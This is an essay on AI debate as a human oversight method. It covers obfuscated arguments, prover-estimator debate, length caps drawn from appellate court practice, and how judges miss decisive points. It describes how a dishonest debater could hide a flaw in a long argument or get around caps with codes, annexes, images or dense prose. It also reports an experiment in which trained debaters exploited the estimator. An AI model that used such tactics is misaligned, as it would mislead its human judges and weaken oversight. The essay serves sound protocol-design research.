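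Random checks work much better if the conclusion would still hold despite some mistakes. For example, Bob could test the claim about 99 papers well by checking just ten. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is either small enough to search or able to withstand a few errors. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

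### Why a length cap is only a partial cure

Ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding a single false step in a 1,000-step argument. A cap of 100 steps would raise that chance to 10%, and a cap of ten steps would raise it to 100%. But an honest debater who needs 1,000 steps would have to leave most of them out, and the judge couldn't tell whether the missing steps were sound.

This could exclude a lot of what an AI system knows. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer that they couldn't prove to a layperson, step by step, in any reasonable time, because they rely on concepts and instincts that would take many pages to justify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same problem, similarly argues that a line of reasoning that is short for a model can become too long to write out once every step has to be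 simple enough for a person to judge.

A word limit may also fail to stop the false arguments. In the OpenAI debates, nobody wrote out the whole argument, because each round explored only one branch of it. If Alice makes two 20-word claims in each of ten rounds, she writes 400 words, which fits easily under almost any cap, even though the complete argument would have 1,024 steps. Limiting the number of rounds would be more effective, but each round helps reduce a hard question to one the judge can answer, and too few rounds would leave the judge with a claim that is still too hard.

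Even a very short argument can have a flaw that nobody can find. Alice's case about RSA-2048 takes two sentences. The judge can read both in seconds and still not know which one is false.

### Making the debater write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem of hidden flaws by requiring a complete argument. As in cross-examination, one debater writes out every step, the other may object to one, and the judge checks only that step. Each step has to be small enough for a person to judge directly.

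The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as the judge. Bob can find a false step by predicting what a person would say about each one, which takes him roughly as long as it took Alice to write the argument. Alice could no longer simply assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, because a person can't judge that directly. She would have to prove it by writing out far too many divisions to be feasible.

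The method needs an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end and that is short enough for the debaters to write. Both debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately. Otherwise, Bob may miss a false step that a person would have recognized.

For judgments people disagree on, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the version in which Alice states a probability and, if Bob disputes it, the judge tests it against many human answers. For example, Alice might leave a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, and predict that 75% of people would agree that the study has a clear methodological flaw.

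This method requires that the conclusion not depend too heavily on any one judgment. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors can change the result. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the method saves nothing. For an argument with 10,000 steps, it saves human effort only if K is well below 100, the square root of 10,000.

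This solves the problem by excluding arguments that are too long to write out, which were a large part of debate's original appeal. Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that if the debaters can write out everything, a developer could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judgment check every step. The 2023 debate still has an advantage over that plan because a person decides the disputed step. But the paper leaves open whether an honest debater can win efficiently when no complete argument of manageable length exists.

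### Asking the opponent for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only one branch, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes."
2. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
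3. Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true, and how their truth is related.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. In the last round, Bob's error is measured against the judge's decision. In earlier rounds, it depends on whether his new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. Later rounds are worth more points so that an honest Alice can recover anything she lost while Bob was lying.

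A debater can win without finding the false step in a long argument if the opponent can't find it either. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one, which is consistent with his belief that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a claim that happens to be true, Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next two rounds, he will usually be off by only 0.1 points at the end, so she gains almost nothing.

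But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, insisting that one of Alice's ten true claims is false and giving each a 10% chance of being the false one. His errors would again be small, and Alice would gain very little. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

An honest Alice therefore needs what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion can't change much unless some of its parts are quite likely to be wrong. If every part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

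probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because the conclusion can be certain to fail when each claim has only a 10% chance of being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is only 4.

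The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Over three rounds, ρ^d is 4³ = 64 for an argument as stable as the drug example and 10³ = 1,000 for the chain in which every claim must be true.

The proof requires more than stability. Alice has to know the right answer to every smaller claim she makes, and Bob needs access to the same knowledge. The proof also allows Bob computation that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so Alice can make only a few claims per round. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer on some of them.

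### Criticism and tests of the repairs

The original proof of the 2025 result defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as authors. The July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

Barnes replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized their method. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscated arguments are, because it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves it unsolved. She noted that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

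Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that nobody knows how many questions have stable arguments. They show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but the judge may struggle to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, ten news reports may look like ten separate pieces of evidence when they are all based on the same mistaken press release.

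In 2026, Li and colleagues improved the guarantee with rules that let Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Under these rules, the guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for it one question at a time.

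The size of this limit is easy to calculate for a claim that rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for three levels. If all 1,000 claims at the bottom must be true, a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time has to check at least

(1 − 2 × 0.05) × 1,000 = 900

of them. This count includes Bob's checks as well as the judge's. A protocol could get around the limit only by using something more, such as knowledge that lets Bob guess where Alice went wrong. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognize when the debaters have such knowledge, so that Bob's failure to find a flaw would be a good reason to trust the argument.

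Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, debated questions from the QuALITY reading test, and larger models decided the final claims. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information, rather than becoming truthful.

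Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain this, and that ordinary training methods may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. Their warning is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about current models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it on the correct answers to the smaller claims, which the larger models supplied. Developers wouldn't have those answers for questions that nobody can check.

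*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and develops protocols without an opponent, in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge.

### Many weak points are a different problem

Lawyers also worry about arguments with too many parts, but each issue in an appeal is usually a separate reason to overturn the decision, and one good issue may be enough. If an appellant raises five independent issues, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and adding more issues would raise it. When an argument has steps that must all hold, adding more steps lowers the chance that it survives. With five independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

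This arithmetic favors raising every issue that might work, but experienced advocates usually advise leaving out the weaker ones, and the US Supreme Court endorsed their view in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). David Barnes, who had been convicted of robbery, wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several claims that the lawyer preferred to leave out. The Court held that the Constitution doesn't require a lawyer to raise every non-frivolous issue a client asks for. Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted an earlier justice, Robert Jackson, who had said that legal contentions "depreciate through over-issue," and praised "winnowing out weaker arguments."

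The Court relied on the experience of lawyers and judges, not on data. The later study of issue counts in the Ninth Circuit doesn't show whether extra issues do any harm.

Psychologists have better evidence that weak material can reduce the effect of strong material. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named this the dilution effect. They found that people made less extreme predictions about someone when irrelevant details came with the useful information. Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found a similar effect in 2017 in six experiments with 3,059 American adults. People who heard a drug's serious side effects together with minor ones judged the side effects less severe overall than people who heard only the serious ones.

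One explanation is that people average the strength of what they hear instead of adding it up. If a strong argument is worth 8 points and a weak one 2, adding gives 10 but averaging gives 5. Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz showed in 2012 that people who put together an offer may not expect buyers to average. In one of their experiments, people would pay an average of $242 for an iPod Touch with a case, but only $177 when the package also included a free song. Yet when others were asked which package buyers would find more attractive, 92% chose the one with the song.

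In these experiments, consumers and students judged products, drugs and descriptions of people, so the results don't show how much a weak issue hurts a lawyer's case. Adding weak arguments may also help persuade readers who pay little attention. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When the exam would affect the students, nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did. When it was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. A judge might therefore hold a long list of weak points against a lawyer when reading carefully but be impressed by it when skimming.

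Dilution gives both lawyers and debaters a reason to drop weak points. If a debater keeps them, the opponent can still answer them, but may not have enough words to answer them all. If a weak point takes 20 words to make and 60 to rebut, and each side has 600 words, one debater can make 30 points and the other can answer only ten. The long list hurts the debater who made it if one refuted point loses the debate, as in the 2018 design. But that rule wouldn't help against a 1,000-step argument with one error if the opponent can't tell which step is wrong.

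## What length limits should a debate protocol set?

A length cap can cause wrong verdicts if it is too tight for an honest debater to make a true argument that needs space, or so loose that the judge runs out of time before reaching that argument. Giving each side half of what the judge can read is a sensible starting point, but this is an inference from arithmetic. Experiments support only the more general advice to set some cap during training, because Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed its AI judge without one.

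### What a cap costs and saves

Suppose a judge has 30 minutes for a debate and reads 240 words a minute, or 7,200 words in all. If each side may write 13,000 words, as in a federal appeal, the judge can read only 28% of the text. With a limit of 3,600 words per side, the judge can read everything, but neither debater can make an argument that needs more words.

A hypothetical set of 100 debates can show how these losses compare. The honest debater needs 1,000 words in 40 of them, 3,000 words in another 40 and 6,000 words in the other 20. Both sides always use every word the cap allows. Each honest argument has one decisive passage, which works only if the whole argument fits under the cap. The judge reads passages at random until time runs out. If the decisive passage is missing or unread, the judge guesses.

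| Cap per side | Share of the text the judge reads | Debates in which the honest argument fits | Correct verdicts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 100% | 40 | 70 |
| 3,600 words | 100% | 80 | 90 |
| 6,000 words | 60% | 100 | 80 |
| 13,000 words | 28% | 100 | 64 |

With a cap of 6,000 words, for example, the judge finds the decisive passage in 60 of 100 debates and guesses correctly in half of the other 40.

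The best cap changes if more questions need long arguments. If 60 debates needed 6,000 words, 20 needed 3,000 and 20 needed 1,000, a cap of 3,600 would give 70 correct verdicts and a cap of 6,000 would still give 80. Nobody has measured how long honest arguments need to be on the questions developers care about, so developers can't yet calculate the best cap.

The assumption that the judge reads at random is also pessimistic. If the debaters could always direct the judge to the decisive passage, even the 13,000-word cap would do no harm. But a judge who reads for the full 30 minutes has no time to think. If the judge keeps ten of those minutes for thinking, there is time to read 4,800 words, or 2,400 a side.

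Shorter arguments may also make debaters easier to train. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study how players learn when they have a huge number of possible moves. A debater that can write n bits of text has N = 2ⁿ possible statements. Over T debates, the debater's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best single statement in hindsight, grows at most in proportion to

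√(T × ln N) = √(T × n × ln 2)

Dividing the total shortfall by T gives an average shortfall per debate proportional to √(n/T). By this formula, a debater with four times as much space would need four times as many practice debates to guarantee the same average. This is only a minor reason to prefer a short cap, because the guarantee is an upper limit on the shortfall and assumes a procedure that can find the best of all possible statements.

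### Five kinds of limit

A protocol can limit length in several ways, which give debaters different reasons to write more or less.

| Limit | What it rewards | How a debater could abuse it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | Making one point at a time | Prolonging the debate to get more turns | Common in experiments, but not compared with other limits |
| Words per debate | Saving words for the points that matter most | Keeping most of them for the last turn | Inferred |
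| Words per disputed claim | Explaining the points on which the sides disagree | Disputing more claims to get more space | Inferred |
| Words the judge must read, with an unlimited annex | Writing out the full argument and summarizing it well | Hiding a flaw in the annex | Theory only |
| A charge per word in training | Leaving out words that don't help to win | Preferring quick, misleading points | One experiment, which charged only for words above a cap |

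A limit on each turn doesn't cap the whole debate unless the protocol also limits the number of turns. Michael and colleagues, for example, capped each turn but let the judge keep asking for more rounds. Leaving the number of rounds to the judge makes sense if the judge can tell when another round is worth reading.

If each debater had a single word allowance for the whole debate, Bob could save 2,000 of his 3,600 words until after Alice's last turn, when she could no longer answer them. Federal appellate rules reduce this problem by giving the final reply its own, shorter limit. A debate protocol could go further by limiting the final turn to a few hundred words and barring new arguments in it.

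A word limit for each disputed claim keeps the debaters' words on the points the judge has to decide. If each side gets 300 words per claim and the debaters may dispute at most 12 claims, the judge reads no more than 7,200 words. Without a limit on the number of claims, a debater could flood the judge with disputes, as the man in Florida flooded a court with 70 separate documents.

Courts already allow a modest annex. According to the Seventh Circuit's copy of the federal rules, an addendum containing statutes, rules or regulations doesn't count towards the length limit. An annex in a debate could hold an entire calculation or a complete list of evidence, and the judge would read only the disputed step, as in cross-examination. This looks like the best option for arguments that break into steps a person can check separately. For other arguments, most of the annex would go unread.

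A charge per word needs no fixed limit. Suppose a debater gets W = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and pays λ for each word it writes:

reward = W − λ × (words written)

If λ is 0.0001, the penalty for a 300-word explanation is 0.03, so the explanation is worth writing only if it raises the chance of winning by more than three percentage points. But the debater would still write 5,000 words if they raised that chance by more than 50 points, so a busy judge needs a length cap as well. The penalty is also larger for the side with more to explain. If a false claim takes 20 words and its refutation takes 300, the honest debater's penalty is 15 times as large.

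Penalizing both debaters for length also means that one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, so both might do better by keeping the debate too short for the judge to decide well. A developer could make gains and losses equal again by adding each debater's penalty to its opponent's reward, but that would encourage brief accusations that take a long time to answer, which is probably worse. A penalty that starts only above the cap, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, mostly avoids both problems.

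For a human judge, it seems reasonable to cap the total the judge must read, penalize debaters during training for any excess, and allow an annex when the argument breaks into checkable steps, though nobody has tested this combination.

### Should both sides get the same space?

Equal limits are the obvious default, especially since Liu and colleagues' detective experiment suggests that judges may favor a side when only that side gets extra text. But equal limits don't always give each side an equal chance to make its case. An accusation may take one sentence while a good answer takes a page of 260 words, so a debater can easily make more accusations than its opponent has room to answer.

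In an ordinary appeal, the rules cap each side's main brief at 13,000 words, but the appellant also files a reply, so it may write 19,500 of the 32,500 words, or 60%. When both sides appeal, the appellee has to defend the ruling on some points and attack it on others in one brief, so the rules allow that brief 15,300 words. The appellant then gets 26,000 words in total and the appellee 21,800.

In *Fleming v. County of Kane* (1988), a ruling on a request for extra pages, the Seventh Circuit rejected the idea that an appellee should get more space merely because the appellant did. The court reasoned that an appellee usually doesn't need a long statement of the facts and can rely on the trial judge's opinion. Sisk and Heise expected a lower cap to hurt appellants more for a similar reason, though they couldn't test this.

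Neither side in an AI debate has a trial judge's opinion to rely on. The protocol can give extra words to a particular role, but not to the honest debater, because nobody knows which debater is honest. For instance, if one debater presents a solution and the other criticizes it, their tasks are different enough that equal word limits may favor one of them.

Researchers could test whether length limits favor one role by running debates on questions with known answers, with the honest debater presenting a solution in half of them and criticizing one in the rest. If judges are right 85% of the time when the honest debater presents and 65% when it criticizes, the critic may need more space. Shifting words between the roles until the gap closes would be a better way to set limits than giving both the same word count, provided that overall accuracy doesn't fall. This is also an inference, and a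 gap could have other causes, such as the order in which the debaters speak.

Limiting the number of objections is a simpler way to deal with accusations that are easy to make, because each side must then choose which ones to raise. If each side may raise only three, page-long answers to all of them take 780 words in total, which leaves most of a 3,600-word allowance for everything else.

### Who should be able to allow extra words?

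A protocol that allows no exceptions will lose some arguments that need more room, but if debaters can ask for more without penalty, they will keep asking. The Third Circuit's *Standing Order Regarding Motions to Exceed the Page Limitations* (2012) reports that parties asked for extra length in about a quarter of that court's appeals, and that 71% of the requests were for more than 20% over the limit. If there was about one request per case, parties in roughly 18% of appeals asked to exceed the limit by more than 20%. The court responded by requiring "extraordinary circumstances" and appointing a panel of three judges to decide all requests for extra length.

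The committee that lowered the federal limit in 2016, however, said it expected courts to allow longer briefs in complex cases, such as those that need an unusual amount of background or an answer to several opponents. The Third Circuit's *Notice to Counsel* quotes this comment and concludes that the strict 2012 order is consistent with it, so the order stayed in force.

In *Fleming*, the Seventh Circuit wanted a request for extra pages to give a specific number and argue why the case required them. The lawyers had asked in good time, said the issues were complex and attached documents from the trial court. The court refused four days before the brief was due, because the lawyers hadn't explained which issues needed the space and the judges wouldn't search the documents to find out.

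AI debaters could follow a similar rule. A debater would name the disputed claim, state how many more words it needs and say in 50 words or fewer what it can't explain without them. Someone other than the judge should decide whether to grant the request, or the judge will spend reading time on requests and see a preview of the argument. A separate AI model could decide cheaply, but debaters might learn to persuade it, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

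If the model agrees, the judge should also get more time. Otherwise, the judge can only read the extra 1,000 words by paying less attention to something else. The opponent should normally get enough space to answer them, which may take fewer than 1,000 words.

The judges in *Fleming* added that they would rather give lawyers more time to shorten a brief than more pages. Extra time suits AI even better, because a model can rewrite a 5,000-word argument many times before a person reads it. A developer could require several attempts at a shorter version before allowing an exception to the length limit. Nobody has tested whether the shorter versions would keep the decisive point.

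### How debaters could evade a cap

Lawyers have tried many ways around length limits, such as changing the type when courts counted pages. In *Kano v. National Consumer Cooperative Bank* (1994), the Ninth Circuit estimated that a brief with tight line spacing and tiny footnotes was really at least 65 pages long, against a limit of 50. A later ruling published by Justia gives the penalty as $1,500. The *Fleming* judges described another case in which a court ordered a lawyer to fix the spacing in a brief equivalent to 70 pages. The lawyer moved the extra text into single-spaced footnotes, which led to a $1,000 penalty.

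Word limits made these tricks useless but encouraged others. In *Pi-Net International, Inc. v. JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2015), a patent appeal in the Federal Circuit, the appellants deleted the spaces between words, so that a 14-word citation counted as one word. When the opponent noticed, the appellants offered a version that replaced citations with codes such as "TOA1," which readers had to look up in a table. Managing IP's *Federal Circuit, Canada copyright, Katy Perry, Twitter, John Oliver* reports that the new version also left out words such as "the" and "a." The judges found parts of it nearly incomprehensible and dismissed the appeal.

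Under a character limit, omitting spaces would have had little benefit. The citation has 77 characters with spaces and 64 without, so removing them cuts its word count by 93% but its character count by only 17%. Codes and missing articles would still save characters.

Some overlong briefs are accidents. FindLaw's *DeSilva v. DiLeonardi* reproduces a 1999 order about a brief that the lawyers had certified at 13,824 words, just under the limit at the time. The brief had 15,056 words, but Microsoft Word's count had left out 1,232 words in 20 footnotes. The judges imposed no penalty, but said that lawyers who used Word weren't entitled to an advantage over those who used WordPerfect, which counted footnotes correctly.

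Developers could make a similar mistake by setting limits in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so an equal token cap can give two debaters unequal space. Words and characters are better units because a human judge's reading time depends more on them.

Parties have also tried to get around length limits by incorporating text from other documents. In the Federal Circuit's *Promptu Systems Corporation v. Comcast Cable Communications, LLC* (2024), Comcast's lawyers tried to incorporate almost 2,000 words from a brief in a related case, which would have put them more than 1,300 words over the limit. They argued that this would save the court time. The judges disagreed because they would have had to look up arguments in several briefs. They also thought it unfair that the opponent had spent part of its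 reply on the problem. They gave the lawyers only a warning.

In *Focus Products Group International, LLC v. Kartri Sales Co., Inc* (2025), a Federal Circuit case about shower curtains, the companies Kartri and Marquis divided the issues between their briefs, and each tried to rely on the other's. Their opponents objected that this would leave their own side only half as many words to cover the same issues. The judges rejected the briefs, but the new versions were still divided, with Marquis spending more than 20 pages on patent infringement and Kartri less than one.

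Because of the word limit, Kartri remained liable for patent infringement after the appeal, while Marquis, which had sold a nearly identical product, escaped liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Word-Limit Snag Means Curtain Seller Can’t Shed Patent Loss* (2025). Enforcing a length limit can therefore produce different results for two parties in much the same position.

Pictures are another loophole. The Ninth Circuit's *Circuit Rule 32-1* (2022) requires lawyers to count by hand any words in an image that they want the judges to read. This includes the relevant words in a screenshot of a document, but not the word on a stop sign in a photograph of an intersection. The court strongly discourages screenshots of long passages, because its rules on type size don't apply to images.

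Most of these tricks have close equivalents for language models. The equivalents and remedies below are inferred from the court cases, not from debate experiments.

| Trick in court | Equivalent in AI debate | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Joined words and unexplained codes | Invented abbreviations and strings of symbols | Count characters and reject undefined abbreviations |
| Footnotes that the software misses | Text in quotations, tables or code that the counter skips | Count everything on the judge's screen |
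| Argument borrowed from another brief | Links to an annex or an earlier debate | Tell the judge to ignore outside text unless a debater quotes it within the cap |
| Issues divided between two parties | Several copies of a model arguing for the same answer | Give each side one allowance, however many copies it uses |
| Text in pictures | Screenshots and diagrams with long labels | Count the words in images |

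A length limit needs a careful rule for quotations, because verified quotations are often the best evidence a judge gets. If quotations are exempt, a debater can overwhelm the judge with them or build an argument out of other people's sentences. But counting them in full may lead debaters to paraphrase instead, and paraphrases are harder to verify. As a compromise, Michael and colleagues counted quotations towards the limit and also capped them separately. Nobody has compared this with other rules.

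Dense prose is the hardest trick to stop, because a debater can follow every counting rule and still write 500 words that take as long to understand as 1,000 ordinary ones. A tight word limit gives it more reason to do so. Developers could measure how long people take to read each side's text and base the penalty on minutes instead of words. This would also penalize debaters for writing about difficult subjects, so developers would need to compare debaters arguing about the same question.

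Developers can enforce a cap with software that rejects an overlong turn before the judge sees it and requires a shorter one. This is gentler than the Federal Circuit's response in *Pi-Net*, where it dismissed the appeal without deciding who was right. If a debate ended in a forfeit, the judge would likewise learn nothing from it about the answer.

### An experiment to choose the cap

Existing studies can't settle the number, because few of them varied length by itself. A direct test would use the same questions at several lengths and give every judge the same amount of time:

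1. Researchers choose questions with known answers, some of which need a few hundred words to argue honestly and some of which need thousands.
2. They prepare debates on each question with caps of 600, 1,200, 3,600, 7,200 and 13,000 words a side. The debaters write for each cap from the start, because a long argument cut off in the middle is worse than one written to be short.
3. They assign judges to questions and caps at random, and no judge sees the same question twice.
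4. Half of the judges get 30 minutes per debate and half get ten. The software records which passages they open.
5. Someone who knows the answer marks the decisive point wherever the honest debater makes it.

Besides comparing accuracy, the researchers could then sort the wrong verdicts by cause. If the honest debater made the decisive point only under a longer cap, the short cap was probably too tight. If the point was in the transcript but the judge never opened that passage, the cap was too loose or the transcript was badly organized. If the judge read the point and still chose wrongly, a different cap may not help.

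The two time limits test whether reading capacity determines the best cap. At 240 words a minute, a judge with ten minutes can read 1,200 words a side and a judge with 30 minutes can read 3,600. If accuracy peaks near those two lengths, developers can set caps based on how much the judge has time to read. If it peaks at the same length in both groups, something else matters more, perhaps how many words the arguments need. If accuracy keeps rising up to 13,000 words, judges are finding the important passages without reading everything, and a tight cap would do more harm than good.

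Such an experiment is expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 290 verdicts in each group. Five caps and two time limits make ten groups, or 2,900 verdicts and about 970 hours of judging. In practice, researchers would need somewhat more, since verdicts on the same question aren't independent. Detecting a five-point difference would take more than four times as many verdicts.

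If two caps lead to about equally accurate verdicts, developers should choose the shorter one, because a person can read three debates at 1,200 words a side in the time it takes to read one at 3,600.

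## How can a protocol keep a busy judge from missing the decisive point?

A judge may miss the decisive point even when a transcript is short enough to read in full. The debaters may never raise it, the judge may skip the passage that contains it, or the judge may read it and give it too little weight. Both omissions and inattention contributed to mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates.

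These risks compound. Suppose the honest debater raises the decisive point in 90% of debates, the judge reads it in 70% of those, and the judge then gives it proper weight 80% of the time. All three happen in only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of debates. If the judge guesses in the rest and is right half the time, 75% of verdicts are right. Getting the judge to read the point 90% of the time would increase that to 82%, whereas getting the debater to raise the point every time would increase it only to 78%. Developers therefore need to know at which step their own protocol most often loses the decisive point.

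### When nobody raises the point

American courts normally decide only the questions that the parties raise, a principle called party presentation. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). Greenlaw had appealed his 442-month sentence for drug and gun crimes, arguing that it was too long. By law it should have been 15 years longer, but the government hadn't appealed. The appeals court added the 15 years on its own initiative. The Supreme Court threw out the increase, although it agreed that the trial court had made a plain error.

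Under a related rule, forfeiture, a party can lose a point by raising it too late or with too little argument. The usual citation is the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. James C. Dunkel* (1991), an appeal from a tax evasion conviction. Dunkel made one of his many objections in a single paragraph without reasoning. The court said that "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs," so such a paragraph would not normally preserve a claim.

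More than 1,500 later cases cite the decision, but Dunkel won a new trial. The Supreme Court had since ruled in another case that an honest misunderstanding of tax law can be a defense, even if it is unreasonable. Dunkel would have lost the argument if the government had objected to his thin paragraph while his case was before the Supreme Court, but it didn't, and afterward it was too late.

Courts give several reasons for these rules. *Greenlaw* assumes that the parties know their own cases better than the judge does and that a judge who goes looking for errors is no longer neutral. The First Circuit adds that judges who did a party's work for her would have less time for litigants who followed the rules.

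A ruling based on a claim that neither side raised can also surprise the losing party, as happened in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). A juror in Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial had visited the crime scene on his own. Sweeney complained only that his lawyer hadn't had the other jurors questioned, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because of combined failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, partly because the state had never had a chance to answer that claim.

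The rules have exceptions. Courts may correct a plain error in a criminal case even if nobody pointed it out, and they sometimes help people without lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court (2020) called party presentation "supple, not ironclad." Judge Oldham wrote in a dissent, quoted in 600 Camp's *Oh buoy, it's the party-presentation principle* (2024), that a judge can also read legal authorities neither side cited, as long as the parties raised the question. SCOTUSblog recalls another judge's remark that judges don't have to dig for buried arguments but needn't be passive either.

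In *Party presentation*, Rory Little criticizes the Sweeney decision for mentioning no exceptions. He argues that lawyers differ in skill and resources, so a rigid rule would punish people for their lawyers' oversights. But he thinks the appeals court should have asked the state to respond to the new points before ordering a new trial.

That compromise suits AI debate well. Developers want the right answer, so unlike the Supreme Court, which respected the government's choice not to appeal, they have no reason to respect a debater's choice to leave something out. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same point. But a judge who knows less than the debaters can easily think of a bad point, and nobody will correct it if the judge doesn't mention it before the verdict. The judge could therefore raise a new point if each debater gets, say, 150 words to answer it. Reading both answers would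 take little more than a minute.

A strict forfeiture rule would also encourage debaters to raise every point they can. The American Judges Association's *The Unfocused Brief* (2012) describes *United States v. Bansal*, in which two defendants raised about 75 issues and the government cited 339 cases in reply. The judges discussed only the issues they thought worth discussing. Debaters have less reason to produce such a list if they may raise only a few points but the judge can ask about a missing one. Training already penalizes an honest debater when an omission loses it the debate.

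### How judges read, on paper and on screens

An argument can be in the record and still be easy for a busy judge to miss. In a case about a search of a doctor's office, the Ninth Circuit (2022) considered an argument that the government had made in one paragraph of a 59-page filing (about 15,000 words, at 260 words a page). The government never reminded the trial judge of the argument, and the appeals court saw no reason why the judge should have recalled it four years later.

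Most judges now read on screens. In *Judge-friendly briefs in the electronic age*, Neiberger surveyed Florida's appellate judges in 2014, and 32 of the 35 who replied read at least half of their briefs on a screen. She reports that people read 10% to 30% more slowly on a screen than on paper, and skim to make up for it. A debate judge slowed by that much would read about 5,000 to 6,500 words in 30 minutes, rather than 7,200. Screens have improved since, but comprehension may still suffer. Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies in 2018 and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper, with a larger gap when time was limited.

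Readers who skim are more likely to miss details than main ideas. In 2009, Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne gave people only enough time to read half of a text. Those who skimmed the whole text remembered the important ideas better than those who read half properly, but they were no better at remembering details or drawing inferences. This is a problem for debate, where a detail such as a date can settle the dispute.

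Where a point appears also matters. ABA Journal's *Do Judges Read Online Briefs Differently?* cites appellate lawyer Martin Siegel, who says eye-tracking studies show that online readers look down the left side of the page for cues, then concentrate on headings and the first sentences of paragraphs. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The Demise of Footnotes* warns that a judge reading on a tablet will probably skip the footnotes. But the eye-tracking evidence comes from ordinary web pages, and the warning about footnotes is a practitioner's opinion. *Writing (and Reading) Appellate Briefs in the Digital Age* (Beazley, 2014) notes that reading researchers rarely study judges or lawyers.

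### Putting the point where the judge will look

Federal appellate briefs must state the issues and summarize the argument before making it in full. Repetition gives a hurried reader several chances to notice a claim, and some courts require it. Nexsen Pruet (2010), a law firm's blog, describes a case in which the Christian Legal Society mentioned a claim only in its account of the facts. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider the claim because it had to appear in the issues, the summary and the argument. In a debate, stating each of five points in 30 words and summarizing each in 60 would take 450 words, an eighth of a 3,600-word allowance.

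Headings that state an argument can help keep a busy judge from missing the decisive point, with almost no downside. Anderson contrasts the heading "Hearsay" with a full sentence stating that the trial court was wrong to admit the testimony, and why. A judge should be able to follow the whole case from the table of contents. In the vacation debate, a skimming judge would learn much more from "The passport can't arrive before the flight to Bali" than from "Travel documents."

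The order of the headings also lets the judge guess each side's best argument before reading any details. In Anderson's example of a car search, the defendant's outline starts with the claim that the police lacked good grounds for the search, while the government's starts with the claim that the defendant agreed to it. The committee that writes the federal appellate rules may also clarify that briefs can open with an introduction. Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, calls introductions common and usually welcome, but says lawyers could read the current rule as forbidding them.

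Exact references to the evidence save the judge from searching for it. The Tenth Circuit requires them even from people without lawyers. In an AI debate, software could check each quotation and show the source next to the claim. This is probably better than a link, because a reader who follows links has to remember the argument while deciding where to go next. Beazley cites research in which people learned more from a text with three to seven links than from one with eight to twelve.

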